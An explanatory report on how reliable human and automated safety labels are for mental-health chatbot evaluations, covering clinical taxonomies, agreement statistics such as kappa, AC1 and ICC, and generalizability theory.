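# How reliable human safety labels are when category definitions become clinically detailed

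## What safety labels are and two ways of making them more detailed

A safety label is a recorded judgement that a message, a chatbot's response or a whole conversation falls in a given category of harm or at a given level of severity. A rater (the person or model that assigns the label) might read a conversation in which someone describes skipping meals and mark it "eating disorder: yes", or read the chatbot's reply and mark it "undesirable". AI developers collect large numbers of these labels to train chatbots, train the filters that screen conversations, and check whether a new model behaves more safely than the last.

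Raters follow written instructions, and the full list of categories and definitions they apply is called a taxonomy. For suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence on chatbots, the definitions now resemble clinical manuals, and clinicians often do the labelling. More detailed definitions sometimes produce more dependable labels. But people use "more detailed" for several different changes to a definition, and some of these can raise agreement between raters while others can lower it.

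"Dependable" also covers two properties, reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent a label would be if another rater assigned it, the same rater assigned it on another day, or someone used another version of the procedure. Validity is how well the label captures what its designers intended. If a team labeled every message containing the word "die" as suicidal, its labels would have near-perfect reliability but poor validity, because "my phone is about to die" would be labeled suicidal.

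### Who assigns the labels and where they go

Some raters are company staff. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, detects users who are planning to harm others, a small team trained on its usage policies reviews their conversations and can ban the accounts, according to the company's *Helping people when they need it most*. Research groups tend to recruit professionals. *CounselBench*, a test of how well language models answer mental health questions, was built with 100 mental health professionals and contains 2,000 expert evaluations. Language models rate the largest volumes of material. In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released more than a million results from automated judges, which had scored over 50,000 simulated conversations between chatbots and users in crisis.

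One use of labels is to train a safety classifier, a model that sorts text into safe and unsafe categories. Engineers adjust the model so that its outputs match the labels on many example messages as closely as possible. The trained classifier gives each new message a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the system acts, for example by showing a crisis-line banner or sending the message to a human reviewer.

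Reward models use labels differently. Raters score a chatbot's responses, or pick the better of two, and engineers train the reward model to predict those judgements. In further training, the chatbot produces many responses, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A modest number of human labels can therefore influence a very large number of automatic scores. A reward model or classifier trained only on labels is not given the definition the raters used. It learns the pattern in their labels, including any habits they developed in cases the definition didn't settle.

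Labels also serve as test results. Developers report a model's safety tests in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives "not_unsafe" scores, the share of responses in which a grading model found nothing that the relevant policy disallows. When a model does the rating, human labels serve as a check on it. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues asked experts to review some of their automated judge's verdicts, and the majority rating matched the judge in 83.3% of those cases.

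Labels can also determine what a test contains. For *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), clinicians adjudicated which conversations in OpenAI's general health benchmark concerned mental health. The paper compared 20 models on the resulting 610 conversations, so different clinical judgements would have produced a somewhat different test.

### OpenAI's mental health taxonomies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how one developer writes and uses such definitions. Staff first map out the types of harm and begin to measure them using tests, real conversations and user research. They review the definitions and policies with outside mental health and safety experts, then retrain the model, change the product and measure again. Throughout, they build and refine the taxonomies, which OpenAI describes as detailed guides to the properties of sensitive conversations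 and to ideal and undesired model behaviour.

A guide like that includes definitions about the user, such as whether a conversation shows signs of mania, and definitions about the model, such as whether it replied well given those signs. A rater who misses the mania will probably misjudge the reply too.

The taxonomies cover mental health, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance. The mental health taxonomy includes psychosis and mania, along with less severe signals such as isolated delusions. OpenAI did not initially focus on depression because its work on self-harm and suicide already addressed the most acute cases. For emotional reliance, raters must separate healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

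More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, from a pool of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Each did one or more of several jobs, and not all of them were raters: the jobs were writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating their safety, and giving general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39–52% fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Their rate of agreement with one another was 71–77%.

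Automated graders scored the updated model as 92% compliant with the taxonomies on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, against 27% for the previous GPT-5. The non-compliant share therefore fell by about 89%, while clinicians saw a 39% drop in undesired responses in the same domain. Because the two comparisons start from different older models, the published figures don't show whether the automated graders were lenient or how much of the improvement depends on who did the rating.

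Small labelling errors matter a good deal here because the cases are rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages, or one in ten thousand, indicate possible psychosis or mania. If a procedure wrongly flagged one ordinary message in a thousand, false flags would outnumber real cases by about ten to one. The company acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines the taxonomies. It described those taxonomies without reproducing their text, so outsiders can see the topics but can't inspect the exact conditions that a rater had to apply. It also did not specify which of the clinicians' ratings were used for training and which for testing.

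OpenAI has kept the three domains since then but changed its testing, policies and training. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported the change most relevant to labelling. The company had worked with mental health experts to revise its policies and training so that earlier signs of distress could change the meaning of a later, ordinary-looking request. It also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry relevant context from one conversation to another in rare, high-risk situations. Someone judging the later conversation may therefore need information that is not in it.

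By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included results from simulated conversations in all three domains. Graders check every response the model gives in these simulations, rather than only the final one as in the standard tests, and the score is the share of responses that comply with policy. The safety policies set stricter thresholds for users under 18 in several areas, including emotional reliance and eating disorders, so the same reply can pass for an adult and fail for a teenager. OpenAI cautions that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare new scores with those in older system cards.

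OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents the company's latest step, an open benchmark it developed with more than 80 licensed experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* criticizes most earlier evaluations for concentrating on emergencies and using "broad, predefined criteria". Two OpenAI system cards from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each have a section on the benchmark. OpenAI is moving towards more specific definitions, so it matters what kind of specificity a developer adds.

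### Splitting, explicit criteria and inference

Category splitting divides one label into several narrower ones. For example, the main table of the 2025 addendum lists thirteen categories, including separate entries for "self-harm/intent" and "self-harm/instructions", while its tests of image inputs use a single "self-harm" category. Splitting the label requires raters to decide which kind of self-harm content they are seeing, as well as whether it is self-harm at all. Two raters who choose the same narrow label must also agree on the broad label that contains it, but raters who agree on the broad label may still choose different narrow ones.

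Explicit criteria make labels more detailed without adding new ones. They are written conditions for when a label applies. For example, raters might be told to mark a label "if the user reports having given up a regular social activity" instead of "if the user seems isolated". This gives them a common standard, so each rater doesn't have to decide what counts as "isolated". The VERA-MH rubric, a scoring guide for chatbot responses to users at risk of suicide, is an attempt to write such criteria for a whole domain.

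Developers often make both changes at once, so the two get confused. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues made their criteria explicit by turning constructs from experts and existing benchmarks into metrics, each with an observable criterion. But their suite also has 809 metrics, drawn from 26 benchmarks, so there are far more separate judgements to make. If raters agreed more or less after such a revision, it would be impossible to tell from the overall agreement figure alone which change was responsible.

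A third change tends to accompany these two: the new definition may require raters to infer a person's state of mind, where the old one required them to observe the text. A rater can check the text to see whether "the user says they have written a farewell letter", but has to infer whether "the user is becoming manic", and two raters can draw different conclusions from identical words.

Developers have good reason to want such inferences, since people in danger often don't say so. The self-harm and violence tests in the GPT-6 Astra card include conversations in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests by the company Mpathic, whose suicide benchmark consists of 300 role plays designed by 50 licensed clinicians. The six models in the study generally handled explicit suicide risk better than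 less clear cases. A companion benchmark on eating disorders includes cues that users present as dieting, discipline or fitness. These results concern chatbots and don't directly measure how well human raters agree, but a label that ignored indirect cues would miss many people in danger.

Transluce ran into the same difficulty when evaluating chatbots. With a working group of more than 30 clinical experts, it defined 14 behaviours to look for. Half are clinically validated and have a well understood effect on people in crisis. Transluce calls the other half exploratory and less clear-cut. One of its grey areas is creative writing about suicide when details suggest that the story may be about the user. An evaluator can observe whether the chatbot wrote the story but has to infer whether it is about the user.

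An explicit criterion can still describe something labelers can't observe. For example, applying the criterion "The attachment is causing the user significant impairment" takes almost as much inference as labeling without a criterion.

### One message under different instructions

Suppose a user writes: "Haven't been to my sister's Thursday dinners since March. You actually get me, they don't. If this app shut down I don't see what the point would be." Two careful clinicians label the message, one who has spent years on a crisis line and another who treats behavioural addictions.

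Under a coarse yes-or-no label for "mental health concern", both annotators answer yes. Their perfect agreement hides that they are worried about different things.

A more detailed version splits the label into psychosis or mania, self-harm or suicide, emotional reliance, and none of these, and has each person choose the main concern. The crisis worker reads the last sentence as a possible suicidal thought and chooses self-harm or suicide. The addiction specialist reads it as dependence on the app and chooses emotional reliance. Their labels have gone from full agreement to none, though neither has changed their mind about the message. Allowing several labels would help a little, since both might then choose emotional reliance, but they would still disagree about suicide.

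The next version drops the split and asks only about emotional reliance, using a checklist. The label applies if the message contains at least two of the following: a stated preference for the chatbot over people, a report of having dropped a regular social contact, and a statement that losing the chatbot would be a serious loss. The raters might disagree about whether "you actually get me, they don't" states a preference, but both answer yes because the missed dinners and the remark about the app shutting down plainly meet the other two criteria.

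Someone then refines the checklist so that dropping a social contact counts only if the user did so *because of* attachment to the chatbot, and all three conditions must now hold. The message gives a date but no cause. The addiction specialist thinks the cause is obvious from the next sentence, while the crisis worker wonders whether there was a family quarrel in March and answers no. The raters disagree again, although the longer definition is arguably closer to what the developer cares about.

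The earlier checklist also had a weakness, because clinicians could agree on an answer while doubting that it identified a problem. If the dinners were miserable and the user is better off without them, both clinicians would still have ticked the box. A similar checklist for suicide risk might require a stated wish to die or to not wake up. The message contains neither, so both raters would answer no, the crisis worker reluctantly, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn not to flag the message.

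## How agreement is measured and why one figure can mislead

When two clinicians have each labelled the same several hundred messages, researchers summarise the matches and mismatches as a single number. There are several common ways to calculate this number, and they can give very different results for the same labels.

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which both raters gave the same label. Raters can agree without exercising any judgement. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.03% of ChatGPT messages indicated potentially heightened emotional attachment. If two raters each flagged 0.03% of messages at random, they would agree on about 99.9% of messages, but a message flagged by one would almost never be flagged by the other.

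### Correcting for chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to deal with this problem:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator of kappa is how far the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

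The common coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance agreement. In Cohen's kappa, it is the agreement expected if two raters chose labels independently of each other but used each label as often as the real raters did. If each rater flags 20% of responses, they would both flag 4% by chance (0.2 × 0.2) and both pass 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so chance agreement is 68%.

Scott's pi, an older coefficient, pools the two raters' labels to estimate chance agreement, which matters when one rater is stricter. Suppose one clinician flags 10% of responses, the other flags 30%, and they agree on 74%. Cohen's kappa uses each clinician's own rate and comes out at 0.24. Scott's pi uses the average rate of 20% for both and comes out at 0.19, which is lower because the clinicians differ in strictness.

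Fleiss' kappa extends the pooled approach to more than two raters. For each item, it calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. If two of three clinicians flag a response, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores one third. Chance agreement is estimated from how often the whole group used each label.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing ratings, and for ordered labels it can count "mild" against "severe" as a worse mismatch than "mild" against "moderate". When two raters use unordered labels, alpha is closer to Scott's pi than to Cohen's kappa because it pools the raters' labels, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, equates alpha with kappa in that case.

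The statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses Cohen's formula but defines chance agreement differently. Gwet supposes that raters are certain about some items and flip a coin on the others. Coin flips produce a match half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items on which someone is guessing. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are split. An even split may indicate a lot of guessing, and a lopsided one suggests little. With two labels, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the raters flag. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this value can't exceed 0.5. Cohen's version, by contrast, approaches 1 as a label becomes very rare or very common.

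*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that each of these chance figures comes from a model of how people would have labelled if they had no real basis for agreeing, rather than from observation.

### What OpenAI's 71–77% could mean

The 71–77% for OpenAI's clinicians is percent agreement on whether a response was desirable or undesirable. The company called this "fair inter-rater reliability" and published no kappa. Calculating one requires knowing how often the clinicians called responses undesirable. The table is based on 74% agreement, the middle of the range, and on the assumption that both raters use the label equally often.

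| Share each rater calls undesirable | Chance agreement (Cohen) | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 15% | 0.75 | −0.02 | 0.65 |

Agreement of 74% is respectable if clinicians called half the responses undesirable, only a little better than chance if they called a fifth undesirable, and no better than chance if they called 15% undesirable. AC1 moves in the opposite direction, rising down the table.

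The published figure does not show which row is closest. OpenAI chose its difficult test conversations because they were likely to draw undesired responses, which suggests the upper rows. But the clinicians found far fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, so the two models' responses belong in different rows. Even if the clinicians agreed equally often on both models, kappa could have been noticeably lower for one of them.

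OpenAI's word "fair" is a weak clue. On the best-known verbal scale for kappa, it means 0.21 to 0.40. At 74% agreement, kappa would fall in that range only if each clinician called between 21% and 32% of responses undesirable (or the same share desirable). But OpenAI does not name a scale and may have used the word in its everyday sense.

### High agreement and low kappa

The same ambiguity appears in studies that publish more detail. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe-Psych, a test of whether language models can detect when they have too little information to diagnose. For the test, two psychiatrists read 1,048 anonymised hospital notes and decided whether each one supported a diagnosis. They agreed on 90.4% of the notes, with a kappa of 0.593 and an AC1 of 0.874.

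Both figures are calculated from the same three percentages: the psychiatrists both called 81% of notes sufficient, both called 9% insufficient, and disagreed on 10%. On average, each called about 86% sufficient. Cohen's estimate of chance agreement is about 0.76 (0.86² + 0.14²), which leaves much less room for agreement above chance than Gwet's estimate of about 0.24 (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

The three numbers also show that when one psychiatrist called a note sufficient, the other agreed about 94% of the time, compared with only about 65% when one called a note insufficient. Safe-Psych is largely meant to test how models handle insufficient notes, so the lower figure matters more, but readers can't see it from the headline 90.4% alone. A third psychiatrist resolved the disagreements. The researchers also warn that results on insufficient notes are less stable because there are so few of them.

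Percent agreement and kappa can rank the same raters in opposite orders. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated judge with two human experts on whether a simulated counsellor's replies were harmful. The judge agreed with expert A on 86.8% of replies and with expert B on 80.0%, yet kappa was 0.327 for A and 0.387 for B. The counts that follow are reconstructed from the paper's precision and recall figures. Expert A called 82 of 91 replies harmful, so a judge that labels most replies harmful will usually match A. Expert B called 67 of 90 harmful, so the judge was less likely to match B by chance. The judge recognised only 4 of the 9 replies that A considered harmless and 9 of the 23 that B did.

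The way researchers choose their sample has a similar effect. For *SalamahBench*, a safety test for Arabic language models, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) had two experts label 1,440 responses. The experts agreed on whether a response was safe in 85.83% of cases, with a kappa of 0.714. They agreed more often on whether it was a refusal, in 90.83% of cases, but kappa was lower, at 0.669. The researchers had picked a roughly even mix of responses that automated filters did and didn't flag as unsafe, but had not balanced the sample for refusals. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.50 for safety and 0.72 for refusals. Kappa for safety would probably have been lower in a random sample of ordinary traffic, where unsafe responses are much rarer.

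The extreme case appears in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used social media posts to track harms from AI. In some subsets, one annotator gave every item the same label, and kappa was 0.000. The formula gives zero here because observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. For example, if one rater says yes to every item and the other says yes to 95% of them, both figures are 95%. AC1 for the same labels would be about 0.95.

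### Whether AC1 is the better measure

Many researchers respond to these cases by reporting AC1, alone or next to kappa, because a low kappa seems to understate the agreement between raters who match nine times in ten. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, compares the two measures on personality disorder diagnoses, citing well-documented statistical problems with kappa. Konstantinidis, Le and Gao ran simulations, summarised in *Multi-Label Agreement*, and found that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. They recommend AC1 where skewed labels and small samples make kappa unstable.

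Kappa is hard to rely on in the *MHSafeEval* comparison because two replies can change it by about half. If the judge had agreed with expert A on two more of the nine replies that the expert labelled harmless, kappa would have risen from 0.33 to 0.49, while AC1 would have risen only from 0.84 to 0.86.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue that AC1 is stable partly because it measures something different from kappa. They show that 2p(1 − p), Gwet's term for chance agreement, is the rate at which two independent raters who each apply a label at rate p would *disagree*. As a label gets rarer, chance agreement becomes more likely, so the correction for it should grow, but AC1's correction shrinks. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates because they never say no to the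 same item. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

Vach and Gerke also reject the claim that AC1 is less biased than Cohen's kappa. Bias is distance from a true value, and the two coefficients estimate different true values. Gwet's comparison took its true value from the same assumptions as AC1, which is why AC1 came closer to it. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a separate role, perhaps with its own verbal scale.

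Neither kappa nor AC1 measures rater skill alone, because both also depend on how common undesirable responses are. Suppose two raters each catch 85% of the undesirable responses, wrongly flag 10% of the good ones, and make their mistakes independently. If half the responses are undesirable, kappa is 0.56 and AC1 is 0.57. If only a tenth are undesirable, the same raters get a kappa of 0.35 and an AC1 of 0.74.

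But only about 49% of a rater's flags are correct in the second batch, down from about 89% in the first. Kappa falls, reflecting this drop, while AC1 rises, so a reader who saw only AC1 would miss it. This seems a good reason to prefer kappa for safety labels, since the rare label is usually the reason for collecting the data, provided there are enough rare cases to estimate kappa. AC1 can reasonably describe how often labels match overall. The counts behind both are more useful than either, because a reader can use them to calculate any of the coefficients and the agreement on each label.

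When a new taxonomy splits a category, each new label has fewer positive cases than the old one did, which can lower its kappa even if raters apply the definitions just as carefully. A fall in kappa after a split is therefore not enough to show that the new definitions are harder to apply.

### Verbal scales

Papers often describe coefficients in words. The most popular scale comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who called values of kappa up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. On the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti's stricter scale, common in clinical research, values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, suggested relying on data only at 0.80 or above and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80.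 The table applies all three scales to kappas from this section, although Krippendorff meant his cut-offs for alpha.

| Kappa | Where it comes from | Landis and Koch | Cicchetti | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Automated judge and expert A, *MHSafeEval* | Fair | Poor | Too low |
| 0.48 | 74% agreement with evenly split labels | Moderate | Fair | Too low |
| 0.59 | Two psychiatrists, Safe-Psych | Moderate | Fair | Too low |
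| 0.71 | Two experts on response safety, *SalamahBench* | Substantial | Good | Tentative only |

Depending on the scale, an agreement value of 0.78 is "substantial", "excellent" or fit only for tentative conclusions. "Fair" is especially ambiguous because it covers 0.21 to 0.40 on one scale and 0.40 to 0.59 on another. *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview*, a study of a psychiatric interview, calls coefficients of 0.25 to 0.34 poor and 0.49 to 0.57 fair. On Landis and Koch's scale, the same ranges would be fair and moderate.

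The cut-offs are conventions. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* recounts that Landis and Koch acknowledged theirs were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide. Nobody derived the cut-offs from the harm that a wrong label does, and a level of disagreement that is tolerable in a survey of chatbot tone might be dangerous in a suicide filter. Psychiatrists have long disputed where such thresholds belong. Kappa also depends on how common a label is, so the same raters can show "moderate" agreement in one sample and "fair" agreement in the next.

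Agreement can also look stronger than it is when a scale made for one coefficient is applied to another. Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, studied how Reddit users describe AI as emotional support. They each coded 100 posts on 13 dimensions, such as whether the user trusts the AI or feels understood by it. Across the dimensions, percent agreement ranged from 74% to 95%, kappa from 0.37 to 0.60 and AC1 from 0.64 to 0.94. They describe the results as "substantial to near-perfect agreement". Those are Landis and Koch's terms for the AC1 range, but their scale was made for kappa, and on it the kappas are only fair to moderate. Vach and Gerke warn against applying the scale this way, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. The wording matters because, after the two discussed their disagreements, their labels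 became the standard for choosing which language models would code the other 5,000 or so posts.

### Ratings on a scale

When raters give scores rather than categories, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from raters and error)

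The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several versions, and one of the most important choices between them for safety ratings is whether to count a consistently strict rater as disagreeing. If one clinician always scores a point lower than another, an "absolute agreement" ICC counts the gap as disagreement and a "consistency" ICC does not. Absolute agreement is usually the safer choice when a fixed score decides whether a response passes.

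The other choice is whether to report the reliability of a single rater or of the raters' average. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored chatbots' answers to questions about back surgery. For patient safety, the ICC was 0.246 for a single rater and 0.494 for the mean of all three. The average is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out. But if a developer has three clinicians rate each response in a test set and only one rate each response in the training data, the single-rater figure describes the training labels.

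An ICC can also fall when the raters haven't changed. Suppose clinicians score severity from 1 to 6, and their scores scatter around each response's true severity with a variance of 0.25, or about half a point either way. If the responses range from harmless to dangerous, with a variance of 2.25 in true severity, the ICC is 0.90. If nearly all are mild, with a variance of 0.05, it is 0.17. The clinicians agree as closely as before, but the responses differ much less in severity. Statisticians call this restricted range.

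In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (Zhang, 2026), nine experts rated 60 answers about the health risks of desk work, 20 each from a specialised chatbot, a general chatbot and standard leaflets. The ICC for the overall score was 0.93, but it was lower within each source, where scores barely varied. The sources' average scores clearly differed (5.06, 4.47 and 4.15 out of 6), so the 0.93 mostly reflects how well the experts could tell the three sources apart. Zhang cautions against taking it as strong agreement on each answer.

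The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can drop below zero when scores barely vary. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, two AI raters both scored one model near the top of the scale, and the ICC for that model was −0.123. The paper attributes this to the lack of variance. It also finds that the two raters interpreted the criteria differently, so restricted range doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

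This problem is likely to become more common as chatbots improve. If most responses to a safety test become acceptable, both kappa and the ICC can fall from one model to the next even though the clinicians rate as consistently as before. Reporting the average gap between raters, in points on the scale, alongside the ICC would help distinguish this from real disagreement. When the ICC is low, a gap of a quarter of a point suggests that the responses are nearly alike, while a gap of two points means that the raters disagree.

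## Generalizability theory: finding where the variation in labels comes from

The ICC separates variation in scores due to real differences between responses from all other variation. When it is low, a developer knows that the scores are unreliable but not why. Some clinicians may be stricter than others, or they may be interpreting the definition differently, and these problems need different remedies.

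Generalizability theory is a statistical method for telling such causes apart. The psychologist Lee Cronbach set it out in 1972 with Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam, in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. The book systematised and extended their earlier research, according to Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001). The method is best known for its use in educational testing, where trained markers apply a rubric to essays much as clinicians apply one to chatbot responses.

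### The main terms

The object of measurement is whatever a study sets out to measure. In a set of labelled chatbot responses, it is usually the response. A facet is a feature of the procedure that could have been different, such as the rater or the day of the rating.

Researchers also have to choose a universe of generalization, the range of conditions over which they want a score to hold. A developer might want the score that any licensed psychiatrist would give, or only the one its own twelve contractors would give. The same ratings can be reliable enough to generalize across those contractors but far too unreliable to generalize across psychiatrists. A response's universe score is the average score it would get across the whole universe.

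In a generalizability study, or G study, researchers collect ratings and estimate how much each facet contributes to the variance. They then use those estimates in a decision study, or D study, to predict how reliable a different procedure would be, such as one with five raters instead of three. Brennan's teaching module, also called *Generalizability Theory* (1992), recommends a crossed G study, in which every rater scores every response. This design lets researchers evaluate the widest range of procedures in the D study.

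### Ranking responses and applying a threshold

In the simplest crossed design, each rater scores each response once, and every score is a sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + response effect + rater effect + remainder

Suppose the mean score on a five-point safety scale is 3.5, one response is safer than average by 0.8, and one clinician is stricter than average by 0.4. The clinician's expected score for that response is 3.9. If the clinician gives it a 3, the remainder is −0.9. Perhaps the clinician objected to something that the others accept, which statisticians call a rater-by-response interaction, or perhaps the clinician was tired and would give it a 4 tomorrow. These two explanations can't be distinguished if each clinician scores each response only once.

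The variances of the three effects are the variance components. Two coefficients combine them, where *n* is the number of raters whose scores are averaged:

relative coefficient = V(response) / [V(response) + V(remainder)/*n*]

absolute coefficient = V(response) / [V(response) + V(rater)/*n* + V(remainder)/*n*]

The relative version is usually called the generalizability coefficient (G), and the absolute version is called the index of dependability (Φ). With a single rater, they equal the "consistency" and "absolute agreement" ICCs.

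The relative and absolute coefficients differ only in that the absolute one counts V(rater), the variance in strictness, as error. If the components were 0.50 for responses, 0.30 for raters and 0.20 for the remainder, one clinician's scores would have a relative coefficient of 0.71 and an absolute coefficient of 0.50. The relative coefficient is enough when the same clinician compares two responses, because strictness cancels out. Judging scores against a fixed safety threshold requires the absolute coefficient, as with the ICCs.

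Differences in rater strictness also matter for rankings when different people rate different responses. Many labelling projects send each response to whoever is available, so a response can rank low just because it went to a strict rater.

The gap between the coefficients can be large. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) gives both ICCs for automated judges of mental health responses. For empathy and helpfulness, the judges' consistency ICCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, but their absolute agreement ICCs ranged from 0.29 to 0.74. On safety, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency ICC of 0.38 and an absolute agreement ICC of 0.22.

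### How many raters a project needs

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored chatbot responses on eight factors. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. These ICCs measure absolute agreement, so each can serve as the absolute coefficient for one rater.

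If *r* is the coefficient for one rater, the coefficient for the average of *n* raters is:

*nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

For boundaries, three raters give (3 × 0.087) / (1 + 2 × 0.087), or about 0.22.

| Raters averaged | Boundaries and disclaimers | Active listening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 42 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

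Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a target coefficient. For a conventional target of 0.80, the number is 4(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 42 raters for boundaries and 10 for active listening. These estimates are rough because the ICCs are uncertain. Across the ICCs' 95% confidence intervals, the number of raters ranges from 29 to 75 for boundaries and from 7 to 15 for active listening.

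Jafari and colleagues had 360 responses and 1,080 scores per factor, or three per response. If 42 psychiatrists had each rated every response, the boundaries factor alone would have needed 15,120 scores. A developer might pay for 42 ratings per response on a small test set, but probably not on training data.

### When raters are not interchangeable

This calculation assumes that the three psychiatrists and the other 39 are exchangeable, meaning that all are random draws from one population. Jafari and colleagues chose their psychiatrists to differ in specialty and theoretical orientation, so the three are not a random sample. Three is also a small sample for estimating how much psychiatrists vary across the profession.

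If a population contains groups with different standards, adding raters still makes the average more stable, but the value it settles on depends on the mix of groups. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, give an example in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called the exchange unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. These groups were small, but if those rates held, a majority would call the exchange unsafe in a large panel of Black raters but not in a large panel of White raters.

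The average can also be a score that nobody would give. Suppose half of all clinicians give a 2 to any response that doesn't remind users they are talking to an AI, and the other half give it a 4. With 42 raters, the average will be close to 3. The developer has to decide whether the reminder is necessary and write that decision into the definition, because recruiting more clinicians can't settle the question.

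Raters who share a mistake cause the opposite problem, a coefficient that is too high. If all 42 learned in training to treat any mention of medication as unsafe, they would agree about the responses that mention it, and the analysis would count their mistake as real variance between responses.

### Facets other than the rater

The formula for adding raters works only when raters are the sole source of error. In a hypothetical example from Brennan's teaching module, students each write essays on several topics. The variance is 0.25 for differences between students, 0.15 for students doing better on some topics than others, 0.04 for raters ranking the students differently, and 0.12 for the remainder. With three topics and two raters, the relative coefficient is 0.74.

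Doubling the number of topics raises the coefficient to 0.82. The single-facet formula would predict 0.85, because it assumes that all the error, including the part from raters, shrinks as topics are added. Assuming that all the error shrinks as raters are added is a more serious mistake. If students wrote on only one topic, even an unlimited number of raters could not raise the coefficient above 0.625. Similarly, a team that tests a chatbot on one type of prompt can't make up for the lack of variety by hiring more clinicians.

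The coefficient also depends on whether a facet is random or fixed. If the examiners always intend to use the same three topics, a student's strengths on those topics count as part of what the exam measures. The coefficient for the same data then rises from 0.74 to 0.88, but the examiners can no longer infer how students would do on other topics.

For safety labels, at least four facets besides the rater deserve attention: the occasion, the wording of the rubric, the model that wrote the response, and the site where the rating took place.

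A clinician may score the same response differently on two occasions. Most studies collect only one score from each clinician, so they can't separate this inconsistency from other residual error. It is easier to measure in automated judges. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, scored emotional support conversations repeatedly with the same judge model and with different ones. Variation between judges was about 15 times the variation between repeats (1.439 against 0.095), so rerunning one judge is a poor substitute for adding another. Human raters may well be less consistent with themselves than these models were.

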